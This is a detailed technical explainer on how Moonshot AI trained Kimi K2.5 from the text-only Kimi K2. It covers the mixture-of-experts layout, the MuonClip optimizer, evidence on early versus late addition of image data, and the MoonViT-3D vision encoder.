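# How Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 from Kimi K2 on 15 trillion text and image tokens

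## Kimi K2, the text-only starting point

Kimi K2.5 is a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026. It accepts text, images and video and answers in text, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Moonshot made K2.5 by further training Kimi K2, a text-only model it had released in July 2025, on about 15 trillion tokens of text, images and video. K2.5 kept K2's size and internal layout and gained a comparatively small network for vision.

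### Tokens, parameters and checkpoints

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. K2's vocabulary has about 160,000 entries. K2 converts each token into a vector (a list of 7,168 numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next token. The adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities are the model's parameters, or weights.

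Pretraining sets the model's weights. The training program feeds the model long stretches of text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that comes next, and shifts every weight slightly to make the right token more likely. Researchers track the error as a "loss", the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. A loss of 1.5 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 22%.

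A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Continued pretraining means loading a checkpoint and resuming the same kind of prediction training, usually on a different mix of data. Moonshot did this on a very large scale to make K2.5. K2 had already been trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion more.

Two other kinds of training follow pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

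A separate network, the vision encoder, has to supply the vectors for an image, because an image contains no words to look up in a vocabulary. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi Team describes an encoder that cuts a picture into 14-by-14-pixel patches and computes a vector for each one. A small network, the projector, then combines the vectors from each two-by-two block of patches into one vector of 7,168 numbers, the length K2 uses for a piece of a word. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels has 1,024 patches, so it becomes 256 vectors. The language model takes these in sequence along with the text, and each counts as one token.

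### A layout borrowed from DeepSeek-V3

Moonshot released K2 in two versions. K2-Base was only pretrained, while K2-Instruct also went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for chat and tool use. Neither accepted images, but Moonshot's *Kimi K2* launch page lists visual understanding among the abilities the company planned to add.

K2's architecture comes from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, which described it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at Moonshot, explained the choice in a post on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Before training K2, Moonshot tested many variants of the architecture at small scale, and the best only matched DeepSeek-V3's. K2 already had two large unknowns, a new optimizer and a much bigger parameter count, and the team saw no reason to add a third just to be different. Moonshot also judged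 that DeepSeek-V3's running costs were about the most it could afford.

Moonshot kept the basic architecture and changed four settings: the number of experts, the number of attention heads, the number of dense layers and the grouping of experts. The figures below come from the Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
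| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Dense layers | 3 | 1 |
| Expert grouping | Yes | No |

### One token's path through a layer

In each of the 61 layers, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms that vector without using any other token's.

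For attention, the layer computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key and divides it by a constant to get a score called the attention logit. A softmax function turns the logits into proportions that add up to one, and the layer mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. Every layer of K2 has 64 attention heads, which do this in parallel, each with different weights.

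A model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step its attention heads use the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Serving software stores these in the KV cache, which becomes very large for long documents. K2 shrinks the cache with multi-head latent attention, a variant taken from DeepSeek-V3. Each layer compresses a token into a short "latent" vector from which it can rebuild the keys and values of all heads. According to *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run such models, the cache then has to hold only the latent vector. For each token in each layer, K2 stores 512 numbers for this vector and another 64 for the token's position, instead of the 20,480 that full keys and values for 64 heads would take. At 16 bits per number, a document of 128,000 tokens needs about 9 gigabytes of cache instead of about 320.

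The feed-forward step holds nearly all of K2's weights. K2's first layer is a conventional "dense" layer, in which one feed-forward block processes every token. The other 60 layers are mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, each with 385 smaller blocks called experts. One of these, the shared expert, processes every token, and a small router selects eight of the other 384 for each token.

After the attention step, the router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives 384 scores, and maps each score to the range from 0 to 1. It then adds a bias specific to each expert and selects the eight experts with the highest sums. The biases affect only this selection. To weight the eight experts' outputs, the router takes their scores without the biases, divides them by their total so that they sum to one, and multiplies them by 2.827. The layer adds the weighted outputs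 and the shared expert's unweighted output to the token's vector, and the next layer repeats the procedure with its own router and experts. By the last layer, the token has gone through 480 selected experts out of 23,040.

The bias is there to spread tokens across the experts. If a router sends most tokens to a few experts, the GPUs that hold those experts fall behind while the others sit idle, and the rarely chosen experts learn little. The usual remedy was to add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but that penalty can make the model worse. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the newer method, in which training lowers an expert's bias by a small fixed amount when it has received too many tokens and raises it by the same amount when it has received too few. The bias affects only which experts are selected, not how much their outputs count.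 Suppose expert A has a score of 0.60 and a bias of −0.05, while expert B has a score of 0.57 and a bias of +0.01. The router selects B because its total is 0.58 and A's is 0.55, but the weight on B's output is still computed from 0.57.

### Where the trillion parameters are

An expert consists of three matrices. Two of them each map the token's 7,168 numbers to 2,048, the expert combines the two results number by number, and the third matrix maps the combination back to 7,168. Each expert therefore has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048, or about 44 million, weights. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, the experts hold about 1.01 trillion weights, which is nearly all of K2's total.

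The picture is different for a single token. Nine experts in each of 60 layers come to about 24 billion weights, and the rest of the active parameters lie in attention, in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, and in the one dense layer. The published dimensions allow a fuller count:

| Part of the model | All weights (billions) | Active for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Selectable experts | 1,014.7 | 21.1 |
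| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Token tables, input and output | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Dense feed-forward block | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Routers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | about 1,026 | about 32.9 |

Both sums are within about 1.5% of Moonshot's figures of 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active ones. The exact counts depend partly on convention. For instance, a token uses only one row of the input table, and leaving that table out lowers the active count to 31.7 billion.

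Models are built this way to reduce the computation per token, which depends on the number of active weights. K2 does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a 33-billion-parameter model, but all of its weights take up memory.

### Why 384 experts and 64 heads

Moonshot had evidence for both of its main departures from DeepSeek-V3, though all of it came from small models.

To choose the number of experts, the Kimi Team trained models that each used eight selected experts and one shared expert per token, varying only the total number of experts. They define sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number active, and they tested sparsities of 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64. Each increase in sparsity lowered the loss without adding computation per token. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with sparsity 8 needed 1.69 times as much training compute as one with sparsity 48, while sparsity 16 needed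 1.39 times as much and sparsity 32 needed 1.15 times as much.

DeepSeek-V3 activates 8 of its 256 experts, a sparsity of 32. Moonshot could expect to use about 13% less compute by raising sparsity from 32 to 48. Compute use kept falling up to a sparsity of 64, but the team stopped at 48 because every increase makes the model harder to spread across machines.

More experts also make the model slower to run. While a model generates an answer, the GPUs spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, and 50% more experts means 50% more expert weights to fetch. Liu put the increase at 2.5 gigabytes per GPU with the experts spread over 128 GPUs.

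Moonshot offset that overhead by using fewer attention heads. DeepSeek-V3 has about twice as many heads as layers, which makes fuller use of the hardware's memory bandwidth. But each head compares every token with the tokens before it, so the computation grows with the square of the document's length. Agents that browse the web or edit large code projects build up very long documents. With 384 experts, going from 64 heads to 128 would add 83% to the computation needed to run K2 on a sequence of 128,000 tokens.

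To measure the benefit of extra attention heads, the Kimi Team trained pairs of models on equal numbers of tokens, one with as many heads as layers and the other with twice as many, at four budgets between 1.2 × 10²⁰ and 9 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Doubling the heads lowered the loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. Around a loss of 1.5, that would raise the typical probability of the right token from 22.3% to between 22.5% and 22.7%. Moonshot decided that this gain did not justify 83% more computation on long inputs, and chose 64 heads. Liu estimates that the smaller attention matrices save 5 gigabytes of memory traffic per GPU, twice what the additional experts add, assuming the particular GPU that Moonshot uses.

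The remaining two changes are minor. Moonshot's engineers found that routers distributed tokens badly only in the first layer, so they made only that layer dense, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has three dense layers. They also dropped DeepSeek-V3's grouping of experts, which was meant to balance the load between GPUs, and let the router select freely from all 384 experts. Liu expected the freer choice to improve the model as well.

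It is hard to know how far these experiments carry over to K2. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, K2's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 3,000 times the largest budget in the attention-head test. Moonshot extrapolated from the smaller runs, and there is no second trillion-parameter model, with 256 experts or 128 heads, to check the result against.

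### MuonClip, the optimizer

The riskier new component was the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into changes to the weights. Gradients measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Most language models have been trained with AdamW, which sets each weight's step size separately, using that weight's recent gradients. Moonshot used Muon, which computes the update for a whole weight matrix at once.

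Muon first adds each new gradient to a running total called the momentum, using M ← μM + G, where G is the new gradient matrix and μ is a number below 1 that makes old gradients fade. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. In a typical update, a few of these values are large and the rest are small, so the weights would move mostly along a few directions. Muon evens out the values by putting M through several rounds of matrix multiplication, called the Newton–Schulz iteration, which pushes every singular value towards 1 and leaves the directions unchanged. With the default coefficients in PyTorch, a widely used training library, one round turns a singular value s into 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two.

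Moonshot had added two refinements to the optimizer in an earlier model, Moonlight. The first multiplies the evened-out matrix by 0.2 and by the square root of the matrix's longer side. The matrix's entries are typically about one over that square root in size, so the multiplication brings them to about 0.2 whatever the matrix's shape, which roughly matches the size of an AdamW step. The second is weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Together they give the update W ← W − η(O + λW), where O is the rescaled matrix, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, 0.1 in K2. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 later used the same method with 0.18 in place of 0.2.

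In the Moonlight experiments, Muon clearly outperformed AdamW for the same model size, data and compute. Moonshot cared about this because good text is limited, so it wanted the model to learn more from each token. Muon needs fewer steps than AdamW to reach a given loss, but each step takes more compute. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a post on speeding up Muon, notes that this overhead grows rapidly with model size.

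Moonshot ran into more serious trouble when it scaled Muon up. It used plain Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, and the largest attention logits quickly passed 1,000. Logits that large can make the softmax put practically all its weight on a single token. According to *Kimi K2*, they usually lead to sudden jumps in the loss, and occasionally to a run that never recovers. The paper charts the test run's logits but not its loss, so readers have to rely on the team's experience for the link between the two.

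The team has only a hypothesis for why Muon makes attention logits grow more than AdamW does. A logit is the product of a query and a key, so its size is limited by how much the query and key matrices stretch their inputs. AdamW's updates are concentrated in a few directions, while Muon's are equally strong in all of them. The team suggests that this makes part of a Muon update more likely to line up with a direction the matrix already stretches strongly, and so stretch it further. Because the logit multiplies the two matrices together, growth in both compounds. The evidence is indirect. In the 16-billion-parameter Moonlight model, Muon produced weight matrices with more evenly spread singular values than Adam did.

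Two established remedies did not fit. One caps the logits after the model has computed them, but the underlying dot products can go on growing. The other, query-key normalisation, rescales the queries and keys themselves, and multi-head latent attention never writes out its keys in full when the model runs. Moonshot's own answer, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights instead. MuonClip is Muon with this step added:

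1. During the normal forward pass, the training program notes the largest attention logit, S, for every head in every layer.
2. Muon updates all the weights as usual.
3. Where S is 100 or less, the program leaves the head alone.
4. Where S exceeds 100, it computes γ = 100/S and shrinks that head's query and key weights so that the same input would give a largest logit of 100.

The last step is more complicated in K2 because queries and keys each have one part for content and one for position, and all the heads in a layer share the position part of the key. Shrinking the shared part would also affect heads that don't need correcting. The program therefore multiplies the content weights of both query and key by √γ and the query's position weights by γ, and leaves the shared key unchanged. If a head's largest logit reaches 400, for example, γ is 0.25, so the program halves the content weights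 on both sides and quarters the query's position weights. Both contributions to the logit then fall to a quarter of their previous size.

During K2's pretraining, the largest attention logits rose quickly to 100 and stayed there for roughly the first 30% of the run. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the attention heads, about 500 of the model's 3,904, triggered QK-Clip at least once. After that, every head's logits fell below 100 and QK-Clip was no longer triggered. The loss had no spikes over the 15.5 trillion tokens.

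The Kimi Team also tested whether clipping harms a model. They trained two small models with 3 billion parameters, one with plain Muon and one with MuonClip at a much stricter limit of 30. The loss curves were almost identical, and later tests showed no significant difference, which is decent evidence that clipping is harmless. The evidence that K2 needed clipping is weaker because nobody trained a trillion-parameter model without it for comparison, though a failed run at that size would have been very expensive.

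### The pretraining run and its result

Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia H800 GPUs, using web text, code, mathematics and reference knowledge, some of it reworded by a language model. Each step processed 67 million tokens in windows of 4,096 tokens. The learning rate stayed at 0.0002 for the first 10 trillion tokens and then fell to a tenth of that over the next 5.5 trillion. In a final phase, Moonshot lowered it further while training on 400 billion tokens at the same window length and 60 billion in windows of 32,000 tokens. The two main phases already account for all 15.5 trillion tokens, so these 460 billion seem to be additional. Moonshot then extended the window to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a technique that rescales the model's position signals. In the K2.5 report, the Kimi Team rounds K2's total down to 15 trillion.

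The resulting base model compared well with DeepSeek's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* model card reports that K2-Base scored 69.2 to DeepSeek-V3-Base's 60.6 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and 70.2 to 60.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems. K2-Base scored slightly lower, 48.1 to 50.5, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Moonshot ran these tests itself, using the same protocol for all models. The two companies' models differ in data, optimizer and architecture, so the scores cannot show which of these differences helped.

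On 6 November 2025, Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a model of the same size that it built from K2 to reason step by step while using tools (Simon Willison, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, 2025). According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help, and its experts run on four-bit weights, a precision that Moonshot built into the model's later training.

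## When to add images: earlier practice and Moonshot's experiment

K2 could not process images, so Moonshot had to decide when in training to introduce them. Before 2026, companies usually used late fusion, in which they finished a text model, attached a vision encoder, and trained the combination on image data for a comparatively short time. In early fusion, the training mix contains image tokens from the first step, and in mid fusion it contains them from about halfway through. Moonshot compared all three in an experiment, and early fusion did best.

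A second choice is how many images to include in the training data. The vision ratio is the share of training tokens that come from images or video. At a ratio of 20%, the model trains on four text tokens for every image or video token.

### The late-fusion recipe

Moonshot cites two 2025 reports as examples of the usual practice, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* from Alibaba's Qwen team and the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Both teams started with a vision encoder already trained on images and a language model already trained on text, and put a new projector between them.

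At first, the language model can't use a new projector's output. Both teams therefore froze the other two networks and trained the projector alone. The training program fed in an image with its caption, measured how well the language model predicted the caption, and adjusted the projector's weights. Once the projector produced usable vectors, the teams trained all three parts together, later moving on to longer documents and videos.

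| Stage | Qwen3-VL | Seed1.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Projector only | 67 billion tokens | 16 billion tokens |
| All weights, main stage | about 1 trillion | 3 trillion |
| All weights, longer inputs | about 1 trillion | 240 billion |
| All weights, longest inputs | 100 billion | none |

ByteDance found that skipping the projector stage gave the model a slightly higher loss and worse performance. Training the encoder together with the projector while the language model stayed frozen was also worse. The team guesses that the encoder then changes to make up for gaps in the frozen language model, and its visual perception becomes less accurate.

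### What the two reports support

*Kimi K2.5* cites both reports for the "conventional wisdom" that adding vision tokens late, at a ratio of "50% or higher", should help a model learn visual skills faster, but the reports support only part of this claim.

They do support the timing. Both teams added images to a language model that had finished its text pretraining.

The ratio of image to text tokens is less clear. ByteDance found that a small amount of text-only data, such as 5%, was enough to preserve the model's language abilities in the main stage. The other 95% or so was image data, but captions and illustrated web pages contain a lot of text, so image tokens made up a smaller share, which ByteDance doesn't state. The Qwen team mixed text-only and image data in unstated proportions and raised the share of text when it moved to longer inputs. It gives ratios only for fine-tuning, where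 two-thirds of the general examples included images or video.

Late fusion can also use a mix that is mostly text. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a comparison of ways to feed images into a model, adds vision to a finished text model with a mix that is 70% text, a figure taken from an earlier model, DeepSeek-VL.

ByteDance says it currently adds vision later for "flexible ablation and fast iterative development", meaning that it makes experiments easier. It names training on all data types from the start as the other common method. The Qwen team doesn't compare timings, and neither team argues in its cited report that late, concentrated image training teaches vision faster.

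### The case for and against waiting

Convenience is a strong reason to add images after text training when the text model is as expensive as K2. Qwen3-VL's four stages add up to about 2.2 trillion tokens and Seed1.5-VL's three to about 3.3 trillion. An image stage of that length would have added 14% to 21% to the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot had already used to train K2. A team can repeat such a stage with a different encoder or data mix, and if the result is bad, it still has its text model.

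Knowing language may also make it easier to learn about images. Researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford tested this in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026). They trained small models on 50 billion vision tokens each and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. More text improved the scores in every category of image question. But the models were trained on text and images together, so the result doesn't show whether the text should come first.

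One objection to waiting is that image training may damage what the model has learned from text. The Kimi Team writes that models adapted this way compromise either their language or their vision. The two reports it cites offer some evidence against this. The largest Qwen3-VL model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks, and ByteDance's 5% of text was enough to keep language skills intact. The Qwen comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image training, because the team also improved its data and used extra computation for training after pretraining. Still, late fusion evidently doesn't have to damage a model's language skills.

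The other objection is that a model that has already learned a great deal from text may learn to guess. Asked for the colour of a banana in a photograph, it can answer "yellow" without using the photograph and will usually be right, so training does little to improve its vision. When the Qwen team prepared reasoning examples for fine-tuning, it guarded against this by discarding any illustrated mathematics problem that a text-only model could solve.

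### Moonshot's three runs

The Kimi Team tested which schedule works best when the total numbers of vision and text tokens are fixed. It trained one model with images from the start, one with images from the halfway point, and one with images only in the last fifth of training.

To keep the totals equal, a run that starts later has to use a higher ratio. Let *s* be the fraction of the run that passes before images arrive, and *r* the vision ratio from then on. The share of vision tokens in the whole run is then

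*v* = *r* × (1 − *s*).

For the three runs this gives 0.10 × 1.0, 0.20 × 0.5 and 0.50 × 0.2, which all equal 0.10, so each model trained on one vision token for every nine text tokens overall. In a run of one trillion tokens, that would be 100 billion vision tokens and 900 billion text tokens. The early model would train on a mix of both throughout. The late model would train on 800 billion text tokens, then on 200 billion tokens split evenly between text and vision, so only a ninth of its text would come after the first image.

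| | Early | Mid | Late | Early minus late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images begin after | 0% | 50% | 80% | |
| Vision to text from then on | 10:90 | 20:80 | 50:50 | |
| Vision knowledge | 25.8 | 25.0 | 24.2 | 1.6 |
| Vision reasoning | 43.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 | 4.8 |
| OCR (reading text in images) | 65.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 | 4.2 |
| Text knowledge | 45.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 | 2.4 |
| Text reasoning | 58.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 0.7 |
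| Code | 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0.8 |

The early model beats the late one in all six rows. Its lead is large in vision reasoning and OCR, and under one point in text reasoning and code. The mid model comes second in all three vision rows, but is 0.1 points ahead of the early model in text reasoning and tied with the late model in code.

The text knowledge result is the most surprising of the six. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, and the late model was trained on most of it without interference from images, yet it scored 2.4 points lower than the early one.

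Moonshot's summary of these numbers is a little confusing. The Kimi Team writes that the vision ratio has "minimal impact" on final multimodal performance, but in the next sentence says that early fusion at a low ratio gives better results. A gap of 4.8 points on a score of about 40 is hardly minimal. The safer reading is that a model doesn't need a high vision ratio to learn visual skills, since the model with the lowest ratio had the best vision scores.

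### The dip in text performance

The Kimi Team also published learning curves, which show each model's scores in the six areas during training. In the mid and late runs, the text scores fall when images are first added and then gradually recover, a pattern Moonshot calls "dip-and-recover". The early run's text scores are steadier.

Moonshot attributes this to the sudden arrival of vision tokens, which disrupts the way the model has learned to represent language. The same attention and feed-forward weights have to process both kinds of token. Once half of the tokens come from images, many of the weight updates improve how the model processes images, and some of them undo settings that worked well for text. The model then has to find new settings that work for both, a switch that a model trained on images from the beginning doesn't have to make.

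This is plausible, and it would also explain why the late model finished behind on text knowledge, since it had only the last fifth of the run to recover. But the curves show scores, and Moonshot reports no measurements of the representations themselves, so it offers no direct evidence for the "representation collapse" it describes in late fusion. It also doesn't discuss whether the late model was still improving when training ended. If it was, somewhat more training might have removed part of its deficit.

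### Problems with the comparison

The late model got its images in a mix five times as dense as the early model's, so the damage could come from the lateness, the density, or both. Moonshot couldn't avoid changing the ratio along with the timing in the design it chose, because by the equation above, each starting point allows only one ratio once *v* is fixed.

A fourth run could have helped to separate the effects of timing and ratio. Moonshot could have trained a model on a 50:50 mix of text and vision tokens for the first fifth of the run and on pure text afterwards. That model would have seen as many vision tokens as the late model, at the same ratio, but early in training. The test would still have been imperfect, because the model might have forgotten some of what it had learned about images while it trained on text alone.

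The learning rate may also have affected the results. The Kimi Team doesn't say what schedule the experiment used. If it was K2's, in which the rate began to fall about 65% of the way through, the early model received about 65% of its vision tokens at the full rate, the mid model about 29%, and the late model none. A late start would then look worse partly because each training step was changing the model less and less by the time images were added. Companies that practise late fusion can avoid this. ByteDance, for instance, gave its main image stage its own learning-rate schedule, with a fresh warm-up.

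Moonshot also doesn't report how large the models were, how many tokens they were trained on, or which benchmarks the six scores come from. It gives one result per schedule and no repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary by chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 58% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone. Gaps of 0.7 or 0.8 points could easily be noise, and a gap of 0.1 is meaningless. The leads in vision reasoning and OCR are harder to dismiss, particularly since the models rank in the same order in all three vision rows. But the rows are not independent evidence, because the same three models produced all of them, and one lucky run would raise several scores at once.

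The experiment also provides little evidence on the question most companies face, which is whether to add images to a good text model they already own or start again. Moonshot asked how best to use a fixed number of training tokens, presumably starting from random weights, but these companies have already used most of theirs. Moonshot itself built K2.5 from a nearly finished K2.

### Apple's study of starting from scratch

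In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) at Apple and Sorbonne University trained 457 models to compare early and late fusion. They use these terms differently from Moonshot, to describe where in the network images and text meet. Their early-fusion models have no vision encoder and take in image patches almost raw, while their late-fusion models first process images in a separate encoder. Early fusion did as well as late fusion, and slightly better at small sizes. Both kinds of model learn from images and text together from the first step, so this main result has no bearing on Moonshot's claim about when images should enter training.

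One smaller experiment in the study concerns timing. Shukor and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on mixed data with models that started from DCLM-1B, a one-billion-parameter text model already trained on more than two trillion tokens. The models that started from DCLM-1B did better at first, but those trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed data. On text, and on documents that mix text and images, catching up could take as long as a trillion tokens.

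If you count the text model's two trillion training tokens, training from scratch needs fewer tokens to reach the same level, and Shukor and colleagues lean towards this conclusion. But a company that already has the text model can reach that level sooner by using it. The study therefore gives Moonshot some support on the fixed-budget question, and it also shows why late fusion was so popular. However, it measured prediction loss on small models, and it didn't hold the total number of vision tokens equal.

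### Meta's experiments on timing

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* comes closer to Moonshot's question, though its models also learn to generate images, which K2.5 does not. In one experiment, the researchers trained models with 2.3 billion parameters on one trillion tokens each. They introduced images after 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of pure text, and from then on used half text and half vision. The later they added images, the worse the models did on general image questions, on reading text and charts, and on generating images.

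This design has the opposite flaw to Moonshot's. The ratio stays the same, so adding images later means training on fewer vision tokens, from 500 billion with the earliest start to 100 billion with the latest. A model trained on a fifth as many vision tokens should be worse at vision whatever the timing. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* gives a rough idea of how much worse. ByteDance found that the loss on its OCR data was proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power −0.18, so cutting the tokens to a fifth would raise the loss by about a third.

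The same confound explains why the two experiments seem to disagree about text. Meta's models were better at language when the text phase was longer, while Moonshot's model that added images late was slightly worse. Meta's model that added images latest trained on 900 billion text tokens and the one that added them earliest on only 500 billion, whereas Moonshot's models all trained on the same amount of text.

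In another Meta experiment, the researchers varied only the proportion of visual tokens. They trained each model on mixed data from the first step, again for one trillion tokens. The average score on image questions was 37.0 when half of the tokens were visual, 38.1 at 30%, and 35.8 at 10%. Cutting the visual share from 50% to 10% lowered the average by about one point, although the score for reading text and charts fell by four, from 25.4 to 21.4. This fits Moonshot's view that training works well with a modest share of images.

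The researchers also compared mixed training with training in separate blocks, one each for text, understanding images and generating images. Every run used the same total amount of each kind of data. They tried all six orders, and none matched mixed training on the visual tasks. Repeating 12.5% of the earlier data in each later block helped only slightly. This is good evidence for mixing, but late fusion as companies practise it is less extreme than training in separate blocks, since they keep training on text after they add images.

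In the cleanest test of timing, the team took five starting points with between zero and 800 billion tokens of earlier text training, and trained each on the same further 200 billion tokens, half text and half vision. The ratio and the number of vision tokens were now equal, so only the amount of earlier text training differed. These models have separate feed-forward blocks for image tokens. The blocks began with random weights in every run, so the team could compare how much each model came to use them.

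The more text a model had been trained on beforehand, the weaker the output of its image blocks, both during training and in use. The model also paid less attention to the image tokens. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and suggest that relying on knowledge from text is easier for a strong language model than learning to use the image. This fits the worry about guessing. Weaker signals can still carry the right information, so they don't prove that the model sees badly, but the drop in attention to the image is hard to dismiss.

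Finally, the team tested timing at a larger scale, with mixture-of-experts models of 13.5 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens. One model was trained on images from the start and the other only after 60% of the run. The early model scored 52.9 on language tests and averaged 41.4 on image questions, compared with 51.8 and 40.7 for the late model. Those gaps are smaller than most of Moonshot's, and they come from a single run of each model.

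The researchers state that both models saw the same number of vision tokens, with the late model's packed more densely into the last 40% of the run. That can't be exactly right, because half of the two-trillion-token run is one trillion tokens, and the last 40% holds only 800 billion, even with no text. The late model probably saw fewer images, which would explain some of its deficit.

The two labs' results do differ on reading text in images (OCR). In Moonshot's experiment, early fusion beat late fusion on OCR by 4.2 points, one of its clearest wins. In Meta's larger test, the late model was ahead on text and charts, 26.2 to 25.2. Image resolution may be part of the reason. Meta's standard setup shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which blurs most small print, while Moonshot's encoders take images at their original size.

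## The vision encoder for images and video

K2.5's vision encoder, MoonViT-3D, has about 417 million weights, calculated from its published dimensions, or 0.04% of the whole model. It is based on SigLIP-SO-400M, an image encoder from Google DeepMind. Moonshot first adapted SigLIP to images of any shape for Kimi-VL, a small vision-language model released in April 2025, and named the result MoonViT. It then extended MoonViT to video to make MoonViT-3D.

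### From pixels to tokens

The figures below are for a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. They follow from the settings in Hugging Face's *KimiK-2.5, KimiK-2.6, KimiK-2.7* (2026), the documentation for a widely used implementation of the model, and from a copy of Moonshot's image-preparation code on Hugging Face.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Pad the edges | 1,932 × 1,092 pixels |
| Cut into patches | 10,764 patches of 588 numbers |
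| Convert patches to vectors | 10,764 vectors of 1,152 numbers |
| Run 27 encoder layers | 10,764 vectors of 1,152 numbers |
| Join each two-by-two block | 2,691 vectors of 4,608 numbers |
| Run the projector | 2,691 vectors of 7,168 numbers |

Black pixels pad the right and bottom edges to make the width and height multiples of 28, because each finished token covers 28 × 28 pixels. A patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, and a single matrix multiplication turns these 588 numbers into a vector.

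The encoder's layers resemble K2's, but they are all dense and have 16 attention heads. Each patch can also use information from any other patch in the picture, whereas a token in K2 can use only earlier tokens. For example, a patch that shows one stroke of a letter can use the strokes on all sides of it.

The projector is two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, with about 54 million weights. It takes the four vectors of a block joined end to end, so merging them loses no information, and it outputs a single vector longer than this combined input. K2 then processes the 2,691 output vectors like any other tokens.

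### Why the original size matters

Many earlier encoders accept only one image size. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes another model that adapts SigLIP to varying sizes, starting from a version that took images of 384 by 384 pixels. Fitting the screenshot into that square would make it five times narrower and almost three times shorter. A letter 10 pixels wide would become 2 pixels wide, and training could not recover the lost detail.

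One way around this is to cut a large image into tiles and encode each separately. But a word or object that crosses a tile's edge gets split, and patches in different tiles can't exchange information inside the encoder. In a pilot comparison, *LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025) found that encoding the whole image at its native resolution gave better visual representations than slicing it.

Larger images take much more computation because attention compares every patch with every other. The screenshot requires about 116 million comparisons per head in each layer, while a 384-pixel square, which has 729 patches, requires about 530,000. Some of this computation may be unnecessary. *LLaVA-UHD v3* added a method to MoonViT that merges patches partway through the encoder, which cut the number of tokens from 1,332 to 655 and the wait for the first word of an answer from 386 to 186 milliseconds. The average test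 score was nearly unchanged, going from 66.2 to 66.3.

By default, K2.5's image processor keeps images at native resolution only up to 16,384 patches, or about 3.2 million pixels, and shrinks anything larger. The 1,920-by-1,080 screenshot fits within that limit, but the processor shrinks a 3,840-by-2,160 screenshot from a 4K display to roughly 2,390 by 1,345.

The Kimi Team's *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version of Kimi-VL that accepts images of up to 3.2 million pixels, four times the original limit. The later version scored 52.8 on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items in high-resolution screenshots, compared with 34.5 for the original. Moonshot had also trained it to reason at length, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the higher limit.

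### Packing images of different sizes

GPUs work best on many images at once, and the simplest way to arrange a batch is a rectangular array with the same number of slots for each image. This wastes space when image sizes vary. Suppose a batch holds the screenshot with 10,764 patches, a photograph with 1,024 and an icon with 128. If each image gets 10,764 slots, the array has 32,292 slots, and 63% of them are empty.

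MoonViT instead uses the packing method from *Patch n' Pack* (2023), the paper that introduced an encoder called NaViT. The program lays all the patches end to end in one sequence of 11,916 and gives the attention code a list of the boundaries between images. Attention then runs only within each image, so the icon's patches never mix with the photograph's. *Patch n' Pack* reports that packing makes training significantly more efficient. Packing also let Moonshot's encoder use the same fast attention code as language models, which already handle documents of unequal length this way.

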